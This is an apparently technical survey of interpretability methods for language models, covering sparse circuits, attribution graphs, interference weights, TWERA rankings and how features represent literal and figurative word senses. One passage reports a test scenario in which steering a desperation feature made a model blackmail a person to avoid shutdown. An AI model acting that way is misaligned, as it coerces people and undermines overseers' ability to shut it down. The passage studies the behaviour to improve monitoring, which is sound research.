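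Cross-layer transcoders can also replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that gives the same behaviour. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model that computes logical functions in a known way. As a result, a list of inputs could predict the output well while skipping the steps in between. This wouldn't necessarily increase Drori's penalty for differences between the two modes, because both modes use the same transcoders.

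### Sparse connections in the model itself

Another option is to train the language model itself with few connections, so that no replacement is needed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The units to interpret are the model's own neurons and channels (single entries of its internal vectors), and each connection is one of the model's weights.

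This largely removes both omissions in Drori's lists. The weights that determine attention and the tokens' initial vectors are sparse, so they can be part of the circuit. One dense table remains, which adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. It affects only the model's final output, so it is never a hidden input to a neuron.

To isolate circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that still performed well with all the others fixed at their average values. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The researchers then chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day reading each by hand.

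The simplest circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 units and 9 connections. In the first layer, one channel is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so this explanation leaves out the other 32, which may matter on other text.

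A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for their interpretation of the circuit, because they hadn't used these inputs to find it. But the circuit is harder to trace than the first, with 283 connections between its six channels and the rest of the network, plus 1,217 more from components that the description leaves out. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, is only partly interpretable.

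The researchers also checked that removing just the circuit's units severely harms performance on the task. They acknowledge that their circuits don't pass a stricter test, in which the supposedly irrelevant units are set to their values on other passages instead of their average values.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found more serious problems when he repeated the work on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the search also found a small circuit, of about 30 units, that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task in which the model had to predict "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units.

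Some units also changed their meaning. One was negative on female names in the reduced model but positive on male names in the original, so an accurate description of the unit in the reduced model would have been wrong for the original. Drori also tested sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. He had searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They had apparently learned to choose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name.

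Drori set the removed units to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits, though he thinks averages might have been more faithful. His results are evidence against the search for small circuits, not against sparse weights. The practical lesson for someone checking a list of inputs is to read each unit's contexts in the original model and to test the explanation on inputs the search didn't use.

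Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, collected the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the tokens and keep working on new text.

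By this standard, 15.0% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model were interpretable, and 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's. The figures for two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but even in the best model about 85% of the sampled weights have no reliable short description. Some of these may have a clear role that the rules can't express, because the rules refer only to nearby tokens and not to what a passage means.

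Gao and colleagues give a nearly complete list of inputs for one neuron in their model, which is active mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights include separate rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. "Detects numbers" is a fair label, but it omits distinctions visible in the inputs.

The main drawback of weight sparsity is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely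 to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a readable sparse circuit can correspond at least partly to what a dense model computes.

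## Features with similar contexts but different connections

Training a model with few connections takes a lot of compute, and a feature in an ordinary model has far too many connections to read. *Circuit Tracing* shortens the list by studying one prompt at a time and ignoring features that aren't active on it. It also groups features with related meanings under a single label. Grouping works when the features in a group do the same job. But two features can have nearly the same top-activating contexts and still feed quite different parts of the model, and a label based on contexts alone will hide the difference.

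### Attribution graphs and grouped features

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens and the error nodes. The weight of each arrow is the source's contribution to the target on this prompt, including paths through attention heads. As in Drori's sparse mode, the attention patterns and the scale of the residual stream come from the original model, so the contributions to a feature, including those from error nodes, sum to its value before the activation function. Coverage is therefore complete by construction, but any part that comes from error nodes is unexplained.

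Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. They then calculate a completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors or removed nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the score falls from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27, so a graph small enough to read comfortably leaves out a good deal.

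The next step is to group the remaining features. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive connections to the same later features, so the researchers merge them into one labelled node, called a supernode. They group features by their contexts, by the tokens they promote or by their connections, depending on the claim they are illustrating. They tried to automate this with clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. The developers of *circuit-tracer* still describe the grouping as "highly manual".

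Some concepts may be represented only by groups of features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although many features promoted the word on some of the prompts. Someone who looked only for a single input feature meaning "say 'during'" would wrongly conclude that the model had no step that promotes the word.

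But the groups are hard to check, because *Circuit Tracing* has no measure of whether the members of a group belong together and leaves readers to judge. It also gives no coverage figure for the simplified diagrams, because the researchers deliberately omit features that are necessary but dull, such as one for "this is a math problem". Some members are an odd fit. For example, the group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

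Labels can also be wrong even when the contexts seem clear. For addition, the researchers could run every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each feature was active. This exposed numerous mistakes in the labels they had written from ordinary contexts. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5 because of the text that followed it, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. In the model, features for the digits being added feed features for the last digit of the sum, so a reader who confused the two would merge two steps of the calculation into one. The researchers expect such errors to be worse for less clear-cut subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

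Steering a whole group of features doesn't show whether each one contributes to the output. In one *circuit-tracer* experiment, Gemma-2 2B received a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Multiplying the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and setting the "California" features to ten times their original values reduced the probability of "Austin" from 44% to 9% and made "Sacramento" the most likely answer, at 30%. This is good evidence that the groups carry information about the state, but one or two of the "Texas" features could be responsible for most of the change.

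### Strong connections that do nothing

A graph for one prompt can't show what else a feature does, so it is natural to look at the connection strength that depends only on weights, the dot product that Dunefsky and colleagues used in their blind studies. But when the researchers ranked the connections of a feature that promotes the names of games by this measure, many of the strongest led to features with no clear relation to games.

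The likely cause is that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so one feature's decoder vector will overlap with the encoder vectors of many unrelated features. This overlap creates connections that WeightLens is designed to filter out as interference. Anthropic's researchers call them interference weights, whether they harm the model's predictions or have no effect.

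*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reproduced the effect in a model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to recover them. The only useful connection is the one from each feature to itself. When two copies were trained from different random starting points, the useful connections were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful and useless connections overlapped in strength, so no cutoff could separate them.

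Large models seem to have the same problem. *Circuit Tracing* sampled 1,000 features from an 18-layer model and searched about 150 million tokens for ones where connected features were active together. Even among the largest positive connections, above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active on the same token. Some of these connections might matter on text outside the sample, but a list of the strongest inputs could easily include several that never affect the output feature.

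A later Anthropic note, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, identifies individual interference weights in a one-layer model trained on text. After the token "IN", the strongest direct connection promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the predictions slightly worse, but other contributions normally outweigh it. When the connections are ranked by their measured effect on the output, the ones promoting "T" and "E" come first. Both are plausible continuations, and "E" completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

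The same note gives an example of a misleading input list. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, but its largest positive inputs come from token positions, and the connection from the line-break token is weak. A second path, through attention, nearly cancels the changes in the position inputs, so their sum stays roughly constant. A reader who listed the strongest direct inputs would conclude that the feature tracks position, even though position hardly affects it.

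Most interference is easy to remove, at least in a model this small. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But the remaining helpful connections outnumber the original model's parameters, so removing interference does not by itself make the explanation short.

### Weighting connections by shared activity

Measuring each connection's effect on the output is impractical for dictionaries with millions of features. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cheaper method, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). For an input feature *i* and an output feature *j* with connection strength $V_{ij}$, it is

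$$\text{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\, a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. The fraction is the input's average activation, giving more weight to tokens where the output is more active. Multiplying by the connection strength gives the input's average contribution on those tokens. The weighting favours strong activations, where a feature's meaning is usually clearer. A simpler version, ERA, averages over all tokens but counts a contribution only where the output is active, however weakly.

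An invented example shows how this changes a ranking. Suppose an output feature promotes the names of games and always has the same activation when it is active:

| Input feature | Connection strength | Average activation while the output is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Sports | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Any noun | 0.01 | 80 | 0.8 |

Chemistry has by far the strongest connection, but it is never active together with the output, so its TWERA is zero. Ranking the connections of the real game-name feature by TWERA likewise removed many unrelated ones and kept the most sensible ones, such as the connection with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

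The last row shows that a tiny connection can rank first if the input is active enough, and in practice many extremely small connections have high TWERA values. The researchers acknowledge that TWERA changes the ranking much more than removing interference would require. The larger change may be justified, since many small contributions can matter, but it tends to favour inputs that do little to explain what makes the output feature distinctive.

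Like the Jacobian method, TWERA misses input features that switch the output feature off completely, because the two are never active together. It also covers only direct connections on the same token, not those through attention.

TWERA values can be added together, which is useful for checking a list of inputs and seems underused. The sum over all of an output feature's inputs is their total average contribution, so comparing the sum for a short list with the output's average activation would give a rough coverage figure. This figure would still omit attention and errors.

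Such rankings also fail to separate some harmful connections from helpful ones. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses a more direct measure of a connection's effect, which it describes as quite similar to ERA and TWERA. For a feature that responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, this measure moved unrelated Arabic-script tokens down the list, but harmful connections remained mixed with helpful ones near the top.

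### Two features for "green"

In *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner used TWERA to separate features that look alike. When asked for the colour of grass in one word, a model answers "Green". Two of the features active on this prompt, A and B, respond to the word "green" and related text. Their top-activating contexts are similar passages of code about the colour, and the tokens they promote most directly are all related to green. They are also active on the same token and are in similar middle layers.

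These descriptions give no reason to favour one feature over the other, but inhibiting B changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting A left it as "Green". An analyst grouping features by context would probably have put both in a group labelled "green". Steering that group would then have changed the answer, which would have seemed to confirm that both features mattered.

Goel and colleagues used TWERA to list the later features that features A and B feed, and the two lists are quite different. Feature A connects to features for six-character hexadecimal colour codes. Some of these predict the next digits of a code, and others respond to the syntax for setting a colour. Feature B connects to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green" itself. Both features respond to green as a colour, so the difference between them is in how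 the word is used, not in whether its meaning is literal or figurative.

If A helps to write colour codes, inhibiting it should affect answers that are codes. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. It normally answers 00FF00, but with A inhibited it answered 0000FF, the code for blue. This is better evidence than the grass prompt alone, because A's connections suggested in advance where inhibiting it would have an effect. The post doesn't include the effect of inhibiting B on the hex answer, which would make the comparison stronger. If that answer also changes, B may be a more general green feature, with A specialised for one format.

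The steering tests also need careful interpretation. In the larger test below, which uses groups like this one, the researchers multiplied a feature's activation by a negative number. This does more than remove the feature, because it also adds the opposite of its normal contribution. A changed answer therefore shows that the feature's direction can affect the output, but not that the model needs the feature to give its usual answer. *Circuit Tracing* also relies on such strong interventions, and its researchers suspect they need them because each feature captures only part of a mechanism.

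A second example uses three features active on a question about the colour of a sapphire. All three seem related to blue if one reads only the tokens they promote. The other evidence separates them:

- Feature 1 has contexts and downstream features that consistently concern naming the colour blue.
- Feature 2 has contexts that look related to blue at first, but it feeds features for red-green-blue colour encodings. On a second reading, its contexts also concern red, green and blue as a set.
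- Feature 3 has contexts and downstream features about colours in general.

Only inhibiting feature 1 changed the answer, from "blue" to "red". A reader could have ruled out feature 3 from its contexts alone. A very careful reader might have ruled out feature 2 the same way, but the connections showed what to look for. When an input feature's label fits the output feature, the most practical check is probably to see what else that input feeds and then reread its contexts.

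### The test on ten groups

To test whether this works beyond a few examples, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in a group look similar, but only one of them changes the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. Opus ranked every group several times, with the correct feature appearing twice in each position, so that a preference for the first or last feature would not affect the score.

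The score is the normalized rank of the correct feature:

$$\text{normalized rank} = \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

The score is 0 if the correct feature ranks first and 1 if it ranks last. Random guessing gives an average score of 0.5 for any group size, because the average rank among *n* features is (*n* + 1)/2. The last column of the table shows the scores as average ranks in a group of five.

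| Information about each feature | Mean normalized rank | Equivalent place out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Top-activating contexts | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| Contexts and promoted tokens | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Contexts and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |

With contexts alone, Opus did barely better than guessing, and the promoted tokens added almost nothing. Downstream features helped more, but even with all the information, Opus was far from reliably picking the right feature. Contexts did poorly partly because the researchers chose groups whose members look alike, so 0.457 does not estimate how well contexts predict a feature's effects in general.

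Ten groups are too few to say much about the size of the improvement. If Opus had guessed one random order for each group, the average score over ten groups would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 to 0.13, depending on the group sizes. The best score, 0.355, is only a little more than one standard deviation below 0.5. Ranking each group several times reduces the effect of order but adds no new features or prompts to the test.

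Comparing two conditions on the same groups is somewhat more informative, because some groups will be hard in both. Even so, adding downstream features to the other two kinds of information raises the average by only 0.091, slightly less than it would rise if the correct feature moved from last place to first in one of the ten groups. Goel and colleagues call the improvement consistent, but whether it came from most of the groups or from one or two can't be determined from averages.

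The table also has no condition that ranks downstream features by plain connection strength, so the experiment is evidence that connections help, but not that TWERA is the best way to choose them. TWERA may even be slightly ill-suited to this purpose, because it averages over tokens where the later feature is active. It therefore favours later features that are rarely active without the earlier feature under study, and those may still be active on only a small share of the tokens where the earlier feature is active.

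Goel and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers found several features related to desperation and raised their activations one at a time. Only one made the model resort to blackmail. That feature was also the only one whose downstream features suggested acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for discussing desperation.

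This result is promising because someone monitoring the model would care much more about features involved in acting on desperation than features involved in discussing it. But it is a single case, and the distinction depends on how someone interprets the downstream features, whose own labels could be wrong in the same ways. Anthropic presents the whole update as preliminary, comparable to a colleague sharing early experiments at a lab meeting.

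### One feature removed in many contexts

The grass and hex prompts suggest that a feature's effect depends on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this on a much larger scale in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. For three types of SAE trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, they removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed.

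The immediate change always lies along the feature's decoder vector, so any difference in direction between contexts arises because the later layers respond differently. Hoang and colleagues measured this difference by treating each set of score changes as a vector and comparing the vectors' directions. If nearly all the vectors point the same way, the feature has one consistent effect. If not, the changes might lie within a few directions or be diffuse, meaning scattered across many.

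They compared two kinds of feature. *Value-like* features carry a fixed piece of information, such as the country that a city belongs to. *Pointer-like* features support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. To find pointer-like features, they looked for features active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as copying, applying made-up rules and translating words. The table adds up the results for all three SAEs, counting a pointer-like feature once for each task for which they selected it.

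| | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| Features with enough contexts to test | 239 | 10,632 |
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| A few directions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 2,589 |
| No pattern that met the criteria | 159 | 5,960 |
| Other patterns | 0 | 26 |

Features with one consistent effect are rare in both columns. About 19% of the value-like features have effects within a few directions, and about 1% of the pointer-like ones do. Both figures depend on the criteria for each pattern, and more than half of the features in each column met none of the criteria. A feature's effect in one context seems to be a poor predictor of its effect in another, at least in this layer of this model.

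The pointer-like features can affect the model's accuracy. In one task, the model has to learn from the prompt which label goes with which trigger words. For one SAE, removing nine of the selected features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples the model had originally answered correctly. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

A feature may promote unrelated tokens because it helps with an operation. A feature for copying, for example, would help to produce "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it has no fixed set of words to promote. Its description could be correct, and the feature could be essential to the answer, even though the tokens it promotes have nothing obvious in common.

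The same feature might still have stable connections, feeding the same later features in every prompt while those features pick out different words depending on the text. Hoang and colleagues measured only the final scores, which combine the effects of all the steps in between, so we can't tell from their results whether the connections are stable or matter in different ways each time. For pointer-like features, a list of downstream features may therefore be much more informative than a list of promoted words. Testing this would require tracing the connections of the same features across the same prompts.

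## Literal and figurative uses of the same words

A reader who finds the same word in all of a feature's top-activating contexts will usually name the feature after that word. This works badly for words with figurative uses. "Fire" usually means flames, but in "his eyes were full of fire" it can mean anger. If a feature is active on both uses, only one meaning of the label "fire" fits an output feature for anger. A reader looking for a repeated word could also miss a feature that responds to "she was furious", "he saw red" and "the crowd was boiling", because these phrases share a meaning but no distinctive word.

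Some features are *word detectors*, which respond to a word in any sense. Others are *sense detectors*, which respond to a meaning however it is worded. Either can be a genuine input to an output feature, but a word detector for "fire" explains much less about an output feature for anger than its label suggests.

No published circuit seems to have an output feature with some inputs that respond to literal uses of a word and others that respond to figurative uses. The closest case is a table of neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). The description of one neuron in layer 26 covers both coldness and emotional detachment, and the table also includes neurons for the word "hot", for heat and for temperature units. But these are neurons, not dictionary features, and the description doesn't include how strongly the neuron responds to each sense. The other evidence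 concerns single features, words, directions or model components, not linked features.

### Single features and word senses

Some features activate similarly on literal and figurative senses. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes a feature for "flourish" and "thrive". It activates at 17.33 on "flourish" in a passage about trees in Costa Rica, and at 16.16 on "thrived" in a passage about the Rolling Stones and controversy. These activations are too similar to support the part of GPT-4's explanation that mentions telling apart the senses of a word.

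Other features do separate a word's senses. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) gave a model the same word in two contexts and compared the most active SAE feature in each. For "space", one feature promoted tokens like "flight" and "gravity", and the other promoted "Layout" and "vacated".

*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) tested whether groups of features can identify a word's sense. It split the model's score for a word into contributions from features, then picked the eight features whose contributions best distinguished each sense in a set of training contexts. In new contexts, these features identified the right sense about 80% to 92% of the time across three models. The test didn't use the features' descriptions, so misleading labels couldn't affect the result. Metaphors may be harder to separate, because a metaphor keeps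 some of the literal meaning, while the two senses of "space" belong to different subjects.

### Idioms

In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose 245 idioms that also make sense literally, such as "kick the bucket". They put each one in an unfinished sentence, like "He would kick the bucket because he was so", and gave it to Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers. If the model continues with "old" or "sick", it is probably treating the idiom as figurative, while "angry" suggests that it is reading the phrase literally.

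The researchers generated two paraphrases of each sentence, one with "die" and one with "kick the container". They used a larger model's predictions for the paraphrases to choose 20 typical continuations for each reading. The figurative score is the total probability of the 20 figurative continuations, and the literal score is the total for the 20 literal ones.

They then removed parts of the model by replacing their outputs on the idiom's tokens with average values. Removing attention in layer 1 lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Removing the MLPs in layers 0 to 2 had a similar effect, but removing either attention or MLPs from layer 4 onwards made almost no difference. Removals in layer 1 affected the paraphrases much less, so that layer seems to do something specific to idioms.

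The researchers also copied the activations of the early MLPs and 20 selected attention heads from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase. On average, the figurative score rose by 0.17 and the literal score fell by 0.29. Copying random components changed each score by less than 0.01. This is good evidence that the selected components help produce the figurative reading, though not for every idiom. The changes in the figurative score had a standard deviation of 0.49. If the score had never fallen, the standard deviation could have been at most 0.38, so copying must have made the figurative reading less likely for some idioms.

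The two readings also reach the final prediction by different routes. Layers 4 to 10 on "because", the word after the idiom, carry mainly the figurative reading, while the literal reading comes more directly from the idiom's tokens. An analyst who listed the input features only on "because", or only on the idiom, could therefore find just one of the readings.

An earlier sentence can change which reading the model prefers. For example, a sentence about a vending machine taking someone's coins makes a literal reading of "kick" more plausible. Oh and colleagues made the idiom's tokens attend to a context that favoured the opposite reading, and found that context has its effect mainly in layers 2 to 6, though a figurative context also had some effect in layer 0. They tested only cases where the model had followed the context, so these layers may not explain its mistakes.

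### Concrete nouns

A model could memorise an idiom as a fixed phrase, but it has to work out many other figurative uses from context. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, studied nouns for things people can see or touch. Such nouns usually become more abstract in figurative use, as when "ladder" refers to a career. GPT-5.1 wrote a literal and a figurative sentence for each of 600 nouns, two people checked them, and the researchers kept 500 pairs. One pair contrasts a rusty chain on a gate with a chain of events.

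After each sentence, Ghosh and Jiang asked the model how concrete the noun was, and read its hidden state at the last token of the question. For each layer, they trained a small network to predict concreteness ratings from these states, using 25,000 Wikipedia sentences labelled with human ratings of the nouns on their own. From layer 2 onwards in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted ratings were higher than the human ratings for literal uses and lower for figurative uses. Three other models showed the same pattern.

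The question comes after the sentence because these models process text from left to right. When a model processes "chain" in "the chain of events", it hasn't yet processed "of events", so no feature on "chain" can use those words. But asking about concreteness may make the model compute a distinction that it otherwise wouldn't. The early separation is therefore only indirect evidence about features on the noun in ordinary text.

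Ghosh and Jiang also looked for a single direction that represents concreteness. In each layer, they subtracted the average state for abstract nouns from the average for concrete nouns, then extracted the main direction that these differences shared. From the middle layers onwards, it separated the literal and figurative sentences with an AUROC of about 0.90. (AUROC is the probability that a random literal example scores higher than a random figurative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

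They then applied the direction to the nouns' own tokens in layer 20 of Llama, this time without a question. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.96 on two collections of metaphors and two of idioms. It was only 0.60 and 0.86 on two collections of metonymy, where a word stands for something associated with it, such as "the church" for its members. Metonymy often replaces one concrete thing with another, so we would expect a direction that measures concreteness to score lower on it.

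When Ghosh and Jiang steered the models along this direction towards concreteness, the models rewrote 67 to 75 of 100 figurative sentences literally, compared with 39 to 52 without steering. When steered the other way, they rewrote only 9 to 15 of 100 literal sentences figuratively, compared with none without steering. The direction influences the output, but it may also carry other information. It can't define figurative language, because some abstract uses, such as "root" in "square root", aren't metaphors. Ghosh and Jiang removed such cases from their pairs.

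### Metaphors without a general marker

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, looked for a general marker of figurative language in Phi-2, another model with 32 layers. The method subtracts the hidden states of two similar prompts and multiplies the difference by the unembedding matrix, which shows the tokens that each prompt favours relative to the other. Tuomi applied it to four adjectives. For "cold", the literal prompt is "The ice in the bucket was extremely cold. The temperature was". The metaphorical prompt describes a cold reception at a party and ends with "The atmosphere was". At the last token in layer 24, the differences favoured these tokens:

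| Adjective | Literal prompt | Metaphorical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | higher, Celsius, Fahrenheit | tense, atmosphere, mood |
| Sharp | blade, blades, stainless | tone, sarcastic, condescending |
| Bright | blinding, intensity, harsh | proud, gifted, amazed |
| Heavy | load, exert, Hercules | mood, tense, gloomy |

The tokens in the last column concern what each metaphor describes, which linguists call its target domain, and none of them means "figurative". The target domain is emotion for "cold" and "heavy", social tone for "sharp", and intelligence for "bright".

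Tuomi then added the literal direction for "cold" to a prompt about a sharp review. A general literal direction should have made "sharp" literal, but the model continued "The tone was" with "below zero". The directions for the four adjectives also differ. The directions for "cold" and "heavy" have a cosine similarity of 0.58, while the direction for "bright" has similarities of only 0.03 to 0.14 with the others.

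Much of this result could come from the prompts, because their last sentences already name the domain. The words "atmosphere", "tone", "mood" and "blade" appear both in the prompts and among the favoured tokens. A useful control would keep "The temperature was" and "The atmosphere was" but leave "cold" out of the sentences before them. Tuomi also limits the claim to these four words and says the paper's examples are the most illustrative of several hundred.

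A direction can detect metaphors even if it accounts for only a small part of how each one changes the hidden state, so the lack of a general marker doesn't necessarily contradict the concreteness direction. Suppose the directions for "bright" and "sharp" have one component in common and are otherwise unrelated. A cosine similarity of 0.03 would then mean that each has a similarity of about 0.17 to the common component. If that component varies little for other reasons, it could still separate literal from figurative uses quite well. The two studies also used different kinds of words and different models, so they may not be measuring the same thing.

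Neuronpedia has a feature in layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B with the machine-written label "instances of figurative language and tones indicating ambiguity". This label is weak evidence for a general marker of figurative language, since such labels are often wrong. Another Neuronpedia feature has a label about the distinction between literal and figurative language. It promotes the tokens "literal", "figur" and "meaning", so it may respond to discussions of figurative language rather than to metaphors.

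Tuomi's study of "hot dog" shows how several components can combine into a meaning that neither word has alone. Tuomi built one direction for edibility and another for being less like a pet, then used them to move the hidden state for "The cold dog was" towards that for "The hot dog was". With only the edibility direction applied in layer 20, food words had 3% of the combined probability of food and animal words. They had 1% with only the other direction and 98% with both. The effect requires both directions, as with the inputs to the *not-good* feature. An input feature for "fire" might likewise matter to an anger feature only when another input indicates that someone is upset.

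### Which layers can tell the senses apart

The three studies suggest that even early layers can contain information about a word's sense:

| Study | Where the researchers read the model | When the difference appears |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Idiom tokens and the next word | Figurative meaning in layers 0–3 of 16, context mainly in layers 2–6 |
| Ghosh and Jiang | End of a question about the noun | From layer 2 of 32, along a single direction from the middle layers |
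| Tuomi | "Was", a few words after the adjective | Clear in layer 24 of 32, earlier layers not reported for metaphors |

Fixed phrases may be easier to recognise in early layers than metaphors that depend on a whole sentence. The food meaning of "hot dog", for example, first appears in an MLP's output in layer 4 of Phi-2. In Ghosh and Jiang's study, the correlation between the predicted ratings and the human ratings of isolated nouns peaks early and then falls. This suggests that the early layers mainly represent a noun's usual concreteness and the later ones adjust it to the sentence. *How do language models understand what you really mean* places the difference between literal and implied meaning mainly in layers 5 to 8 of the 12 in GPT-2 small. Implied meaning depends on context, as metaphor does, though the two aren't the same.

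A layer can contain this information without its dictionary having a feature for it. A network trained on the hidden states can combine information from many features, even if none of them separates the senses alone. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) found that early-layer features in circuits for ambiguous sentences were largely word detectors. Later layers can have them too. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), the selected activations of a feature for "act", "acting" and "acted" were all in layer 3, but those of a feature for "free" and related forms were all in layer 11. An early input labelled "fire" is therefore probably a word detector, but a later one needs testing as well.

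### An invented anger feature

Suppose that an output feature responds to anger and has two listed inputs, labelled "fire" and "boiling". To find out what the inputs respond to, a reader needs contexts that vary the wording and the sense separately. The activations in this table are invented, and all of them are for the last word of the context:

| Context | Sense | "Fire" input | "Boiling" input | Output |
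|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the insult, his eyes were full of fire | Anger | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| After the insult, his eyes were full of rage | Anger | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| After the lightning, the barn was full of fire | Heat | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After the lightning, the barn was full of flames | Heat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hearing the lie, she was boiling | Anger | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Hearing the lie, she was furious | Anger | 0 | 3 | 4 |
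| Left on the stove, the soup was boiling | Heat | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Left on the stove, the soup was bubbling | Heat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clue to the sense always comes before the last word, because a feature on that word can't respond to anything later.

The "fire" input is a word detector. Its activation is the same whether the word describes angry eyes or a burning barn, and it is inactive on "rage" and "flames". The output feature is a sense detector, with an activation of 4 in every angry context and zero elsewhere. The "boiling" input is a mixture of the two. The word "boiling" adds 3 to its activation and an angry context adds another 3, so it is also active on "rage" and "furious", which its label doesn't suggest.

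The reader might accept or reject the "fire" input depending on how they collect contexts. Its top-activating contexts in a large corpus would probably be mostly about burning buildings, so the reader might reject it as unrelated to anger. If the reader looked only at contexts where the input and output are both active, as in the tables for Jacobian SAEs, every example would be about anger and the input would seem to fit.

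One pair of contexts is rarely enough, because the sentences also differ in other ways. For instance, only the angry "fire" sentence mentions eyes. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes a feature whose top contexts suggested that it responds to verbs that go with body parts, a pattern its automatic label had missed. Paraphrases can also introduce differences. *Floating or Suggesting Ideas?* (2026) compares metaphorical and literal phrases with the same meaning to find the linguistic properties that systematically distinguish them. Using several paraphrases would make it less likely that one of these properties explains the result.

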